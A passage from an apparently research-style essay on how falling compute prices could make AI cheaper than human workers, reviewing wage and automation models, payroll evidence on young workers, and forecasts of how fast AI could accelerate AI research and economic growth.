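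A glut of chips would lead low-wage employers to switch to AI sooner. An owner who has already paid for a chip earns more by renting it out at any price above its running costs than by leaving it idle. A GB300 system in the Artificial Analysis test used a little under one kilowatt per chip, which would cost about ten cents an hour at a typical industrial electricity price. Rents could therefore fall far below $5.45 before owners switched chips off. Top models would then become affordable for work worth only a few dollars an hour.

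A glut that made chips cheap to rent would also discourage new orders. Memory makers would postpone new production lines and lenders would want their money back, so capacity could stop growing just as low rents attracted new customers. An employer who replaced staff during the glut could face higher prices a few years later, once those customers were using all the spare chips.

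## Wages and the demand for human labour once AI is cheaper

Wages vary much more between countries than chip rents do, so they help determine which work AI takes over first. Wages may also fall once AI competes for the work, which would slow the switch to AI.

### Which jobs and countries come first

The median American software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, or about $65 an hour over a 2,080-hour year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau puts the median for customer service representatives at $21.53 an hour, and O*NET's *National Wages* shows that a tenth of them earn $15.27 or less. In Manila, call-centre agents earn an average of 114.50 pesos (about $1.86) an hour, according to Payscale's *Average Call Center Agent with Customer Service Skills Hourly Pay in Philippines*. Pay-survey sites are rough guides, but this figure fits the range of $243 to $1,948 a month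 that Fortune (2026) reports for Filipino call-centre workers.

The last two columns show how long it takes for the AI's cost to fall from the developer's level to each worker's. They assume that an AI needs the same amount of compute to replace an hour of each job, and that compute gets cheaper at either Roodman's average rate or the slower rate for older abilities.

| Worker | Hourly pay | Delay at 13-fold a year | Delay at 4.7-fold a year |
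|---|---|---|---|
| US software developer | $65.38 | none | none |
| US customer service, median | $21.53 | 5 months | 9 months |
| US customer service, lowest-paid tenth | $15.27 | 7 months | 11 months |
| Manila call-centre agent | $1.86 | 17 months | 28 months |

A 35-fold difference in pay delays the switch by only a year or two, because compute prices are falling so fast.

AI can become cheaper than low-paid workers before it becomes cheaper than high-paid ones, because jobs need very different amounts of compute and the cutoff depends on the wage relative to that amount. An hour of a developer's work may require a top model that reads millions of tokens, while a call about a lost password needs only a small model and a synthetic voice. If a developer earns 35 times as much as a call-centre worker in Manila, but an hour of the developer's work takes more than 35 times as much compute,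 AI would become cheaper than the call-centre worker first. A good voice AI already costs much less than an Indian call-centre worker, so on price alone, AI is probably already cheaper than people for some low-wage work.

An American employer may also have to compare the AI with a worker abroad. If a company can already send its calls to Manila, the AI has to cost less than Filipino workers, not just less than the company's American staff. Cheap foreign labour therefore delays the automation of jobs that can move abroad. But it also concentrates those jobs in large outsourcing firms, which handle enough calls to spread the set-up costs of automation.

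The economist Torsten Slok, quoted by Fortune, argued that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show up first in the Philippines and India, where outsourcing is a major employer. Instead, Philippine outsourcing employment nearly doubled to two million over ten years, and national unemployment fell from 9% in 2021, when the pandemic had made it unusually high, to about 4% in March 2026. This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but it is less informative about rich countries, because low pay makes outsourced work less profitable to automate, even though the work is often routine and therefore easy to automate.

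The occupations where AI first becomes cheaper than human labour won't necessarily be the first to lose jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for software developers and testers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, while customer service jobs shrink by 5%. If AI halves the hours developers spend on each program and customers order three times as many programs, developers work 50% more hours in total, which is possible only while people still do part of each program.

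### Why falling wages slow automation

If displaced workers look for other jobs, they push wages down, and a firm then saves less by replacing the next worker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, examined whether this is enough to stop firms from automating too much. In their model, N identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate, starting with the easiest. The share is

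α = (w − c − ℓ/N) / k

- w is the wage for a task and c is the cost of having AI do it.
- ℓ is the spending the whole industry loses when AI replaces a worker, because that worker can no longer afford as much.
- k measures how quickly tasks get harder to automate.

Suppose an industry has seven firms, a task costs $20 with a person and $6 with AI, and k is $20. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each displaced worker then costs the industry $7 in sales, but the firm that replaced the worker loses only $1 of that, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the firms could agree to maximise their joint profit, they would count the full $7 and stop at 35%. Without an agreement, each firm gains by automating more than 35%, whatever its rivals do.

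Now let wages fall while everything else stays the same. Before AI, workers earned $2,000 for every 100 tasks.

| Wage per task | Share automated | Workers' income per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 65% | $1,090 |
| $15 | 41% | $1,067 |
| $10 | 18% | $878 |
| $6.32 | 0% | $632 |

Lower wages save jobs, but workers as a group end up with less money. At a wage of $6.32, nobody loses a job to AI, but everyone earns barely more than the AI costs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution". Automation in this industry alone couldn't produce the bottom row, because wages would not have fallen if no firm had automated. But wages could fall that far if AI displaced workers in other industries and they looked for jobs in this one.

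The claim that firms automate too much depends on stronger assumptions than the claim that lower wages slow automation, which requires only that firms compare costs. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent their profits there, or if AI made the products much cheaper, customers would have less reason to cut back.

Banerjee and Wang (2026) found in *The Reverse Big Push* that firms may still replace their staff when wages fall. They studied local services in which a human team earns more from each extra customer than an automated service does. Suppose keeping the full team costs a firm an extra $100,000 in wages and earns it an extra ten cents for every dollar of local demand. When demand is $1.2 million, the team brings in an extra $120,000, so the firm keeps it. If other firms automate, demand drops to $800,000 and wages fall by 10%.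 The team then costs an extra $90,000 but brings in only an extra $80,000, so this firm automates too.

If wages had fallen 25% with the same drop in demand, the firm would have kept its team. The outcome depends on whether automation reduces customers' spending by more than it reduces the cost of staff. When it does, the same town can settle into either high or low employment, partly depending on what firms expect of each other. These figures are invented, and neither model has been fitted to a town or industry that automated with AI.

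### The argument that wages could fall below subsistence

Lower wages would slow automation only until the AI became cheaper again. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argued that human pay could eventually fall below what a person needs to stay alive. Barnett was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as technology that can substitute for people in all work. The argument has five premises:

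1. AI can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear.
2. The number of AI workers can grow faster than some of the other things production needs, such as factories, land and energy.
3. Extra workers add less and less to output when those other inputs don't keep up.
4. Technical progress can't make up for this forever.
5. An AI worker can cost less to run than a person costs to feed.

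The third premise comes from a standard formula for output, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds:

w = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Suppose the weights on labour, capital and land in production are a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and 0.1. If AI increases the supply of labour tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, because the supply of land has not grown. If technology then becomes twice as productive, wages end up 59% higher than at the start.

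So the argument doesn't clearly predict whether wages will rise or fall in the first years after AGI. Barnett expects AI to help build factories and speed up research, which he thinks could raise wages for many years. The pessimistic conclusion depends more on the long run, when technical progress must slow. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to expect a limit eventually, but it doesn't show that the limit is close enough to affect anyone now alive.

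Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages towards subsistence, but wages could not stay below that level because hungry people died or had fewer children. AI workers don't need food, so their numbers could keep growing even after human wages fell below subsistence. They could also bid up the price of land that people need to grow food.

Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his personal guesses rather than results of the formula. He did not predict mass starvation, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

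### Comparative advantage and the price of compute

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if an AI is better at every task, both sides gain when people do the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Barnett accepts this but points out that it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of pay.

Suppose an AI chip can write 100 letters or settle ten complaints in an hour, while a person can write one letter or settle half a complaint. The person is 100 times slower at letters but only 20 times slower at complaints, so the person should settle complaints. An hour of the person's work then saves three minutes of chip time. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, an employer would pay the person no more than ten cents for that hour. If the chip rents for $400 an hour, the employer would pay up to $20.

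Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derived this result for a whole economy. Once AI can do all work and compute is abundant, the wage of people with a given skill approaches

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace them

The second term refers to the most compute-hungry task workers can do, because doing that task saves the most compute. If AI could do everything a software developer does at the 3% cost ratio from METR's tests, replacing an hour of the developer's work would cost about $2 in compute, and hourly pay would fall towards that amount. Today's jobs are messier than those tests, so replacing an hour of work would cost more. A chip shortage would raise the figure further, so expensive compute keeps wages higher as well as delaying substitution.

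Restrepo also proved that total wages end up no lower than before AGI, which seems to contradict Barnett. In the proof, a group of workers can move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would already have moved if they could earn more there, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high. The result covers only the sum of all wages, so individual occupations can still lose heavily. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero as the owners of compute collect nearly all of the growth.

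The two results differ mainly because of land. Restrepo's proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland, its workers have to outbid AI companies for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof then fails. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and landowners would gain what workers lost, though that gain would not help workers who own no land. Restrepo has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.

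In Restrepo's model, the way wages fall also depends on what had been holding automation back. If AI can do a task but firms lack the compute to run it, they switch gradually as compute gets cheaper, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet do the task, pay can drop suddenly when a good enough AI model appears. Much office work looks more like the sudden case, because the compute for it is already cheap.

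### Tasks that stay human

People could earn far more than the cost of compute if AI still could not do some necessary tasks. When machines make everything else cheap, the tasks that only people can do limit output, so their price rises. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this as a race between automation and the accumulation of machines, including compute.

In the simplest version, a worker and a machine (one unit of capital) are equally good at any automated task. Wages stay above the machine's price until the share of automated tasks passes K/(K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. With three machines per worker, the limit is 75%. Workers are still scarce in the remaining tasks when 70% are automated, but at 80% there are too many workers for those tasks, so some have to compete with machines and everyone's wage drops to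 the machine's price. Building more machines raises the limit, to 90% at nine per worker.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant share of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Rise at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse sooner |
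| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail stays hard | Collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

A burst of automation can make wages collapse even if AI never learns to do everything. Wages recover in the simulation because owners keep investing until workers are scarce again, but that may not help someone who needs a job before then. Korinek and Suh also found that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough work for people, such as the work of priests and judges, even when machines could do it.

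People may keep doing physical work for longer, even without any such decision. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that movement and manipulation need far more compute than office work. In this version, people keep essential physical jobs, and a share of national income, for as long as compute is too scarce to replace them. But displaced office workers could crowd into those jobs and push down pay, as new workers did in handloom weaving.

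Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asked when humans become like horses, which kept no economic role on most farms once tractors were cheap enough. He concluded that less knowledgeable workers become redundant only if three things are true at once:

- AI can finish the work without any human step.
- There is more compute than useful work for it to do.
- Turning a vague need into a clear, checkable task costs more than the AI's result is worth.

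If an AI's answer is worth $10 and preparing the task costs $4, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again. Compute then earns $6 a task, so firms will still pay people whose work saves compute. If preparation costs $12, firms create no new tasks, compute sits idle, and the AI displaces everyone who knows less than it does.

Radiology is Garicano's example of the missing human step. AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model had outperformed radiologists on some tests. Yet demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record highs, because difficult cases and legal liability still require a person. Rising chip rents in 2026 suggest that compute isn't in surplus either. But when Garicano's conditions fail, pay is guaranteed only to stay above zero, which leaves Barnett's objection to comparative advantage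 unanswered.

New occupations have absorbed many workers in the past. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of work in 2000, or roughly one percentage point a year. If AI displaced people several times faster than that, new occupations might come too late for many of them. New occupations would also help only if AI couldn't do those jobs as well, and Barnett's first premise implies that it could.

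### What payroll records show so far

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

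Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where AI mainly helps people with their work.

Base pay hardly changed, so there is little sign yet that falling wages are slowing automation. Pay may adjust more slowly than hiring. The payroll figures also exclude bonuses, shares and people who were never hired.

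AI may not have caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, adds that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring vary with the method used. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations. AI plausibly caused part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

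Esposito and Zhang found no effect of AI on jobs across whole industries, using government data on jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that were already open before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, no faster than in the preceding years, and new workplaces added more jobs than these lost. An industry one standard deviation more exposed to AI lost an extra 1.1 percentage points at existing workplaces, with a standard error of 1.9. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it doesn't rule out an extra loss of four points.

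The two findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations make up a small part of most industries, so a 19% gap among them could be too small to notice in an industry's total. The telephone operators' losses were similarly easy to miss in figures for the employment of all young women.

### Sudden and gradual gains

Esposito and Zhang used their model to calculate how AI should affect payrolls. They raised the efficiency of AI by 50% and cut the effort needed to start a new project by a quarter. If firms can't immediately sell more, they need fewer paid hours to produce the same output. Hours recover as existing firms expand and new products require staff.

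| How the efficiency gain arrives | Largest fall in paid hours | Time until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| At once, and firms can expand immediately | 0.07% | 4.1 years |
| At once, and firms take years to expand | 4.6% | 3.0 years |
| Over seven years, and firms take years to expand | 0.23% | 6.8 years |

Real wages fall by 9.2% at first in the second case and by only 0.1% in the third. In all three cases, paid hours after 15 years are about 0.3% higher than they would have been without the gain. That recovery depends on how much extra leisure people choose as they get richer. If they choose more than the main version assumes, hours are still about half a per cent lower after 15 years, although people consume more.

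Esposito and Zhang conclude that the data rule out a sudden 4.6% fall, which would have been visible in American payrolls. A fall of 0.23% would be too small to see, so the absence of an effect in their industry data is what they would expect whether AI is spreading over seven years or has no effect on employment. Both work at micro1, an AI company that may have an interest in the more reassuring interpretation.

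The simulated gain is also small compared with recent progress. A 50% rise in efficiency cuts the compute cost of a task by a third, whereas Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall cuts it by 92%. In the model, paid hours take three years to recover from one sudden 50% gain. If firms adopted several such gains within those three years, each could reduce hours again before people had found work after the previous one.

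## How the date of cheap AI labour affects takeoff speed

The world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown 4.6-fold a year. If that growth continues and AI learns to do a job two years later than expected, about 21 times as many copies can start work in the first month. A later date can therefore make the change more sudden. Takeoff speed depends on how much compute is available when AI gains an ability, and on what the extra AI workers can achieve.

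### Expensive at first or cheap from the start

Suppose AI learns to do all of an engineer's job, and 20 million chips are available to run it. Running one copy might take 1,000 chips or only one. Suppose also that better algorithms and new chips increase the number of copies tenfold each year.

| Time since the ability arrived | Copies, at 1,000 chips each | Copies, at one chip each |
|---|---|---|
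| None | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 1 year | 200,000 | 200 million |
| 2 years | 2 million | 2 billion |
| 3 years | 20 million | 20 billion |

If a chip rents for $5 an hour, a copy of an AI worker that needs 1,000 chips costs $5,000 an hour. Only a few buyers can afford it at first, and use spreads to lower-paid work as the price falls. A copy that needs one chip costs $5 an hour, less than almost any engineer in a rich country, so employers everywhere have a reason to switch at once, and the only remaining delay is the diffusion lag.

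In this second situation, called a hardware overhang, enough hardware to run a vast number of copies exists before the software does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). Even without an overhang, the wait in this example is only three years, because the time a price takes to fall to a given level grows only with the logarithm of the starting price.

An overhang can exist even when every chip is in use, because owners can quickly move chips from less valuable work to AI workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started at 1% or less, but chip factories could not have expanded production that quickly.

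Current AI is closer to the overhang for some work than for other work. On METR's tests, compute cost about 3% as much as a person for tasks that the agents could only just manage, so the ability was cheap when it arrived. The hardest results are more expensive. For example, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If developers spend more on inference to reach abilities early, more of those abilities will be expensive at first and spread gradually. This expensive period may be short, though, because the price of a newly reached benchmark score has been falling 75-fold a year.

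### The argument for a fast takeoff

The argument that cheap AI labour would transform the economy or research within a few years has four premises:

1. Compute limits the number of AI workers, whereas the number of human workers depends on how long people take to raise and train.
2. When AI becomes cheaper than people, enough compute already exists to run a great many copies.
3. More AI labour brings proportionately more output or research.
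4. The gains feed back into cheaper inference and more chips.

Copying AI workers and having plentiful compute would alone produce a single jump in the supply of labour. Growth would keep accelerating only if the extra labour were productive and some of its output made further AI labour cheaper.

Few people dispute that AI workers can be copied easily, but where people have to check the work, the number of reviewers still limits how many AI workers can be used. If one person can review 20 agents, a million agents need 50,000 reviewers, and training a reviewer takes as long as it did before.

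Whether there is enough compute depends on which work the AI workers are meant to transform. If a fifth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate ran top models, the agents would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees. That would be a very large addition to the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but a small one to a world labour force of more than three billion. AI research needs far fewer workers. A few tens of thousands of copies of a good model would match the human researchers behind recent progress, and the leading developers already have enough chips to run them.

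### Why AI research may come first

AI becomes cheaper than human labour sooner in jobs with high salaries. Suppose a researcher costs $500 an hour and an ordinary software developer $65. If both jobs needed the same compute per hour of work and the price of compute fell 13-fold a year, AI would become cheaper than the researcher nine or ten months before it became cheaper than the developer.

AI companies also already own or rent chips, and they pay the cost of inference rather than the price they charge customers. Anthropic's estimated margin of over 80% on token sales implies its own cost is less than a fifth of the list price. This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because a chip running an internal agent can't serve a paying customer at the same time.

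Much of the work is also easy to check. If an agent claims to have made a training program faster, the company can run the program and time it. Other parts of research are harder to grade, and models have done worse at them in METR's tests. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early evidence from a new test, InnovationEval, suggests AI cannot yet do so.

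### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may rate each other too generously. The share is also a poor measure of how much faster the work went. If people still did the other 74% at their old pace, and nothing else changed, progress would be at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), however quickly Claude worked.

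According to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team looked for a speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic by spending 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team tracked scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

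Faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also found that AI had yet to carry out any major, high-impact model-training task independently.

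An experiment can separate AI's effect from everything else that changes at a company. METR previously compared developers working with and without AI, but it reported in February that its newer data probably missed the most active AI users (METR, 2026). Developers who expected AI to help them greatly were less willing to take part, and METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

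In November METR piloted a design in which every participant gets AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since both groups had AI, this measures the gain from a better model, not the total gain from AI. It also comes from a single task with an automatic score, the kind of work that suits AI best.

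METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer the overall productivity gain from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding had been half of the job, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work limits output less strictly, and Kwa concluded that individual researchers were probably more than twice as productive. A commenter objected that faster coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with the conclusion.

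### Weak links

The claim that more AI labour brings proportionately more output is the easiest of the four premises to doubt. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which every task is essential:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i.
- αᵢ is the weight of task i, and the weights add up to 1.
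- σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, tasks are "weak links", so unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite.

If σ is one half, and AI multiplies the output of a share s of equally important tasks by x, total output grows by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/x)

| Share of tasks AI does | Total output if AI does them 10 times over | Total output if AI does unlimited amounts |
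|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Unlimited AI labour in half of the tasks only doubles output. In this example, output would double again if the people who did those tasks moved to the other half, spreading everyone over the remaining tasks. But most of the possible gain still comes from automating the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data since 1950. They found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, so most of the benefit of automation came from moving work to machines that kept improving. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

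In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, after the last weak links are gone. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, since damaging one link can be enough to do great harm.

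The figures come from a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to identify which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement they call heroic. A larger weakness is that both simulations base their pace on the past, while the price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling far faster than computer prices ever did. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to the model, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to come earlier. The weak-link mechanism is convincing, but how long it delays a takeoff depends on when AI can do the last tasks, and we can't infer that from historical data.

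### Experiments and teams of agents

AI research has its own bottlenecks, including compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, ten times as many AI researchers would mostly be waiting for compute, and running them would use some of the chips needed for experiments. Better researchers may need fewer or smaller experiments, but the only attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

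Some discoveries may also be useless without a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute are both 10, and together they give an AI an ability of 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 would change nothing, because training compute has become the limit. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress depended on scale in roughly this way. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing so fast, and they might find other kinds if that growth stopped.

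Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents brings very steeply diminishing returns. He reports that at OpenAI, token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. At that rate, ten times as many tokens would yield about 25% more experiments. Naam accepts that large teams of agents solve many problems faster, but he finds that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems.

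If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent agents will solve it, and with 1,000 agents success is almost certain. But running more copies doesn't help if the problem needs an idea that the model never has. Copies of one model also tend to try the same approaches, so their attempts are not fully independent. And someone has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a research plan.

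The Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample to the strongest version of Naam's view, because a swarm solved a famously hard problem, but nobody has reported how far a hundred agents would have got. The OpenAI figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because tokens per researcher measure spending on AI rather than useful labour, and because agents may improve each experiment instead if chips already limit the number of experiments. Naam's argument is still a strong objection to forecasting research output by multiplying the number of agents by the output of one.

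### Growth models with feedback

Hanson's 2001 model shows how cheap machine labour could speed up growth even if it did nothing for research. Machines first complement people, and wages rise. Once machines have taken over a job, firms can buy more labour for it in the same way that they buy more equipment. A simplified version of the mechanism gives a steady growth rate of

g = (a + s × p) / f

- a is the rate of general technical progress.
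- s is the share of production costs that goes to machine labour.
- p is the rate at which the price of that labour falls.
- f is the share that goes to inputs firms can't multiply, such as people and land.

Suppose general productivity grows by 1% a year (a) and machine prices fall by 20% a year (p). If computers account for 2% of costs, and people and land for 68%, the economy grows by about 2% a year. If the computer share rises to 40% as machines take over labour, and the share for people and land drops to 30%, growth rises to 30% a year. Hanson's own model also gives an increase of tenfold or more. In the simplified version used here, nearly all of the increase depends on machines continuing to get cheaper. If their price stopped falling, growth would drop to about 3% a year.

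Hanson took the falling price as given. In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson let AI speed up the fall. The model uses "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. AI then helps improve algorithms and chips, and its earnings attract more investment, all of which raises effective compute further.

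Davidson measured takeoff from the point at which AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point at which it could do all of them. His central guess was that crossing this gap would take roughly 10,000 times more effective compute. The length of the takeoff is the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. In the table, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and only the pace of algorithmic progress varies.

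| Pace of algorithmic progress | Time to gain a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| As in the past | 3.5 years |
| Twice as fast | 2.5 years |
| Five times as fast | 16 months |
| Ten times as fast | 9 months |

Doubling the pace of algorithmic research shortens the takeoff by only a year, because much of the growth comes from hardware, which does not speed up. Davidson, whose model includes the feedback, gave about a 50% chance that the takeoff would last less than three years and a 25% chance that it would last less than one. The result is sensitive to the size of the gap, which nobody can measure directly.

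Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a full model of the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many digital workers are available to do them. Part of the extra output pays for more AI. Unlike a simple growth formula, GATE makes rapid expansion of factories and data centres more expensive than gradual expansion, and users can add limits on land or energy.

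In GATE's default runs, investment in AI far exceeds what companies actually spend, and growth accelerates well before AI can do everything. Both results depend heavily on the model's assumption that a single planner knows how much compute each task will need and invests for everyone's benefit. Real investors are unsure of the returns, and investment is slower in a version of the model that includes this uncertainty. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data.

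The hardware part of the feedback loop is slow. AI might design a better chip in a week, but the manufacturer still has to build and equip a factory. For a takeoff to happen within a year or two, most of the gain would have to come from algorithms that run on existing chips.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the algorithmic feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The test is whether three numbers multiply to more than 1:

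(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI ability) × (AI ability per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. The feedback is therefore self-sustaining if each point adds at least 15% to research effort (1 divided by 6.5). At 15%, a 2.7-fold gain produces enough extra research to make the next such gain just as quickly.

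To estimate the real figure, they took Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold increase works out to 9% per point, compounded. Even this figure, which is probably too high because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, is below the threshold. If they were really twice as productive, each point added only about 4%. Naam's own rough calibration, from an earlier article, put the feedback at a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength.

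These averages cover almost two years and may hide a recent rise. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest points may be worth more than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Research could accelerate sharply for a few months and then slow down again. A short period of fast progress, such as the one METR found at Anthropic, is therefore weak evidence of a sustained takeoff.

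A takeoff in AI research may not spread to the rest of the economy at the same speed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it could do all AI research, but notes that hardly anyone has worked out how long specific technologies would then take to build. The one public example it found is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system built by robots, which could double in size within weeks. That calculation assumes abundant robot labour, which cheap inference alone doesn't provide.

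### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

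Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected a slower transition, gave a much later date in a debate the same month. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled that in a 2023 debate his timelines were about ten times as long as those of Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. The ratio is still about the same, with one side expecting a wait of a year or so and the other about 13 years, although they are not dating exactly the same event.

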